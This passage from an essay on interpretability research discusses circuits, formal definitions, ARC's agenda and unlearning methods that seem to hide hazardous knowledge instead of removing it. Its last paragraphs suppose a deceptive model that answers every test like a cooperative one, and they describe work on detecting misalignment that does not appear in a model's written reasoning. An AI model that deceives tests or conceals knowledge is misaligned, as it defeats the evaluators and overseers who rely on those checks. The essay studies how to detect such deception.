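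Researchers are therefore closer to agreeing that neurons are readable than to agreeing on a unit of explanation. Many explain behaviour in terms of circuits, groups of neurons that work together, but *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) argues that nobody has a clear account of what makes a group of neurons a circuit. A cryptographer can define a forgery without describing how the forger works, but a definition that refers to a network's reasons for an answer needs some account of what those reasons are.

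### A language or a source of evidence?

Interpretability's exact definitions mostly use mathematics from other fields. The no-coincidence conjecture is a statement in complexity theory, Wu and colleagues' theorem belongs to probability theory, and causal abstraction comes from the theory of causal models. They define when an explanation exists, or when an estimate or a simple model is accurate, but not what behaviour is acceptable. ARC's plan requires a mathematical function that scores a model's outputs, and ARC says in its 2026 overview that the search for one is perhaps the most neglected part of the agenda.

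For now, interpretability mainly provides evidence about properties that people define in other terms. For example, "unlearning" methods aim to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, and developers measure success by how badly the model then does on a test of that knowledge. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that most of the methods it tested seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A model can therefore do badly on the test and still have the knowledge. Companies increasingly want such evidence from interpretability. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully decomposing networks, towards work such as detecting misalignment that a model doesn't express in its written reasoning.

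Some definitions may have to refer to a network's internals. A deceptive model and a cooperative one could give the same answers in every test, so no definition based on those answers can distinguish them. ARC hopes to detect when a model gives a good answer for the wrong reasons by comparing how it produced that answer with how it normally produces good ones. This method would address deception directly, but ARC writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.
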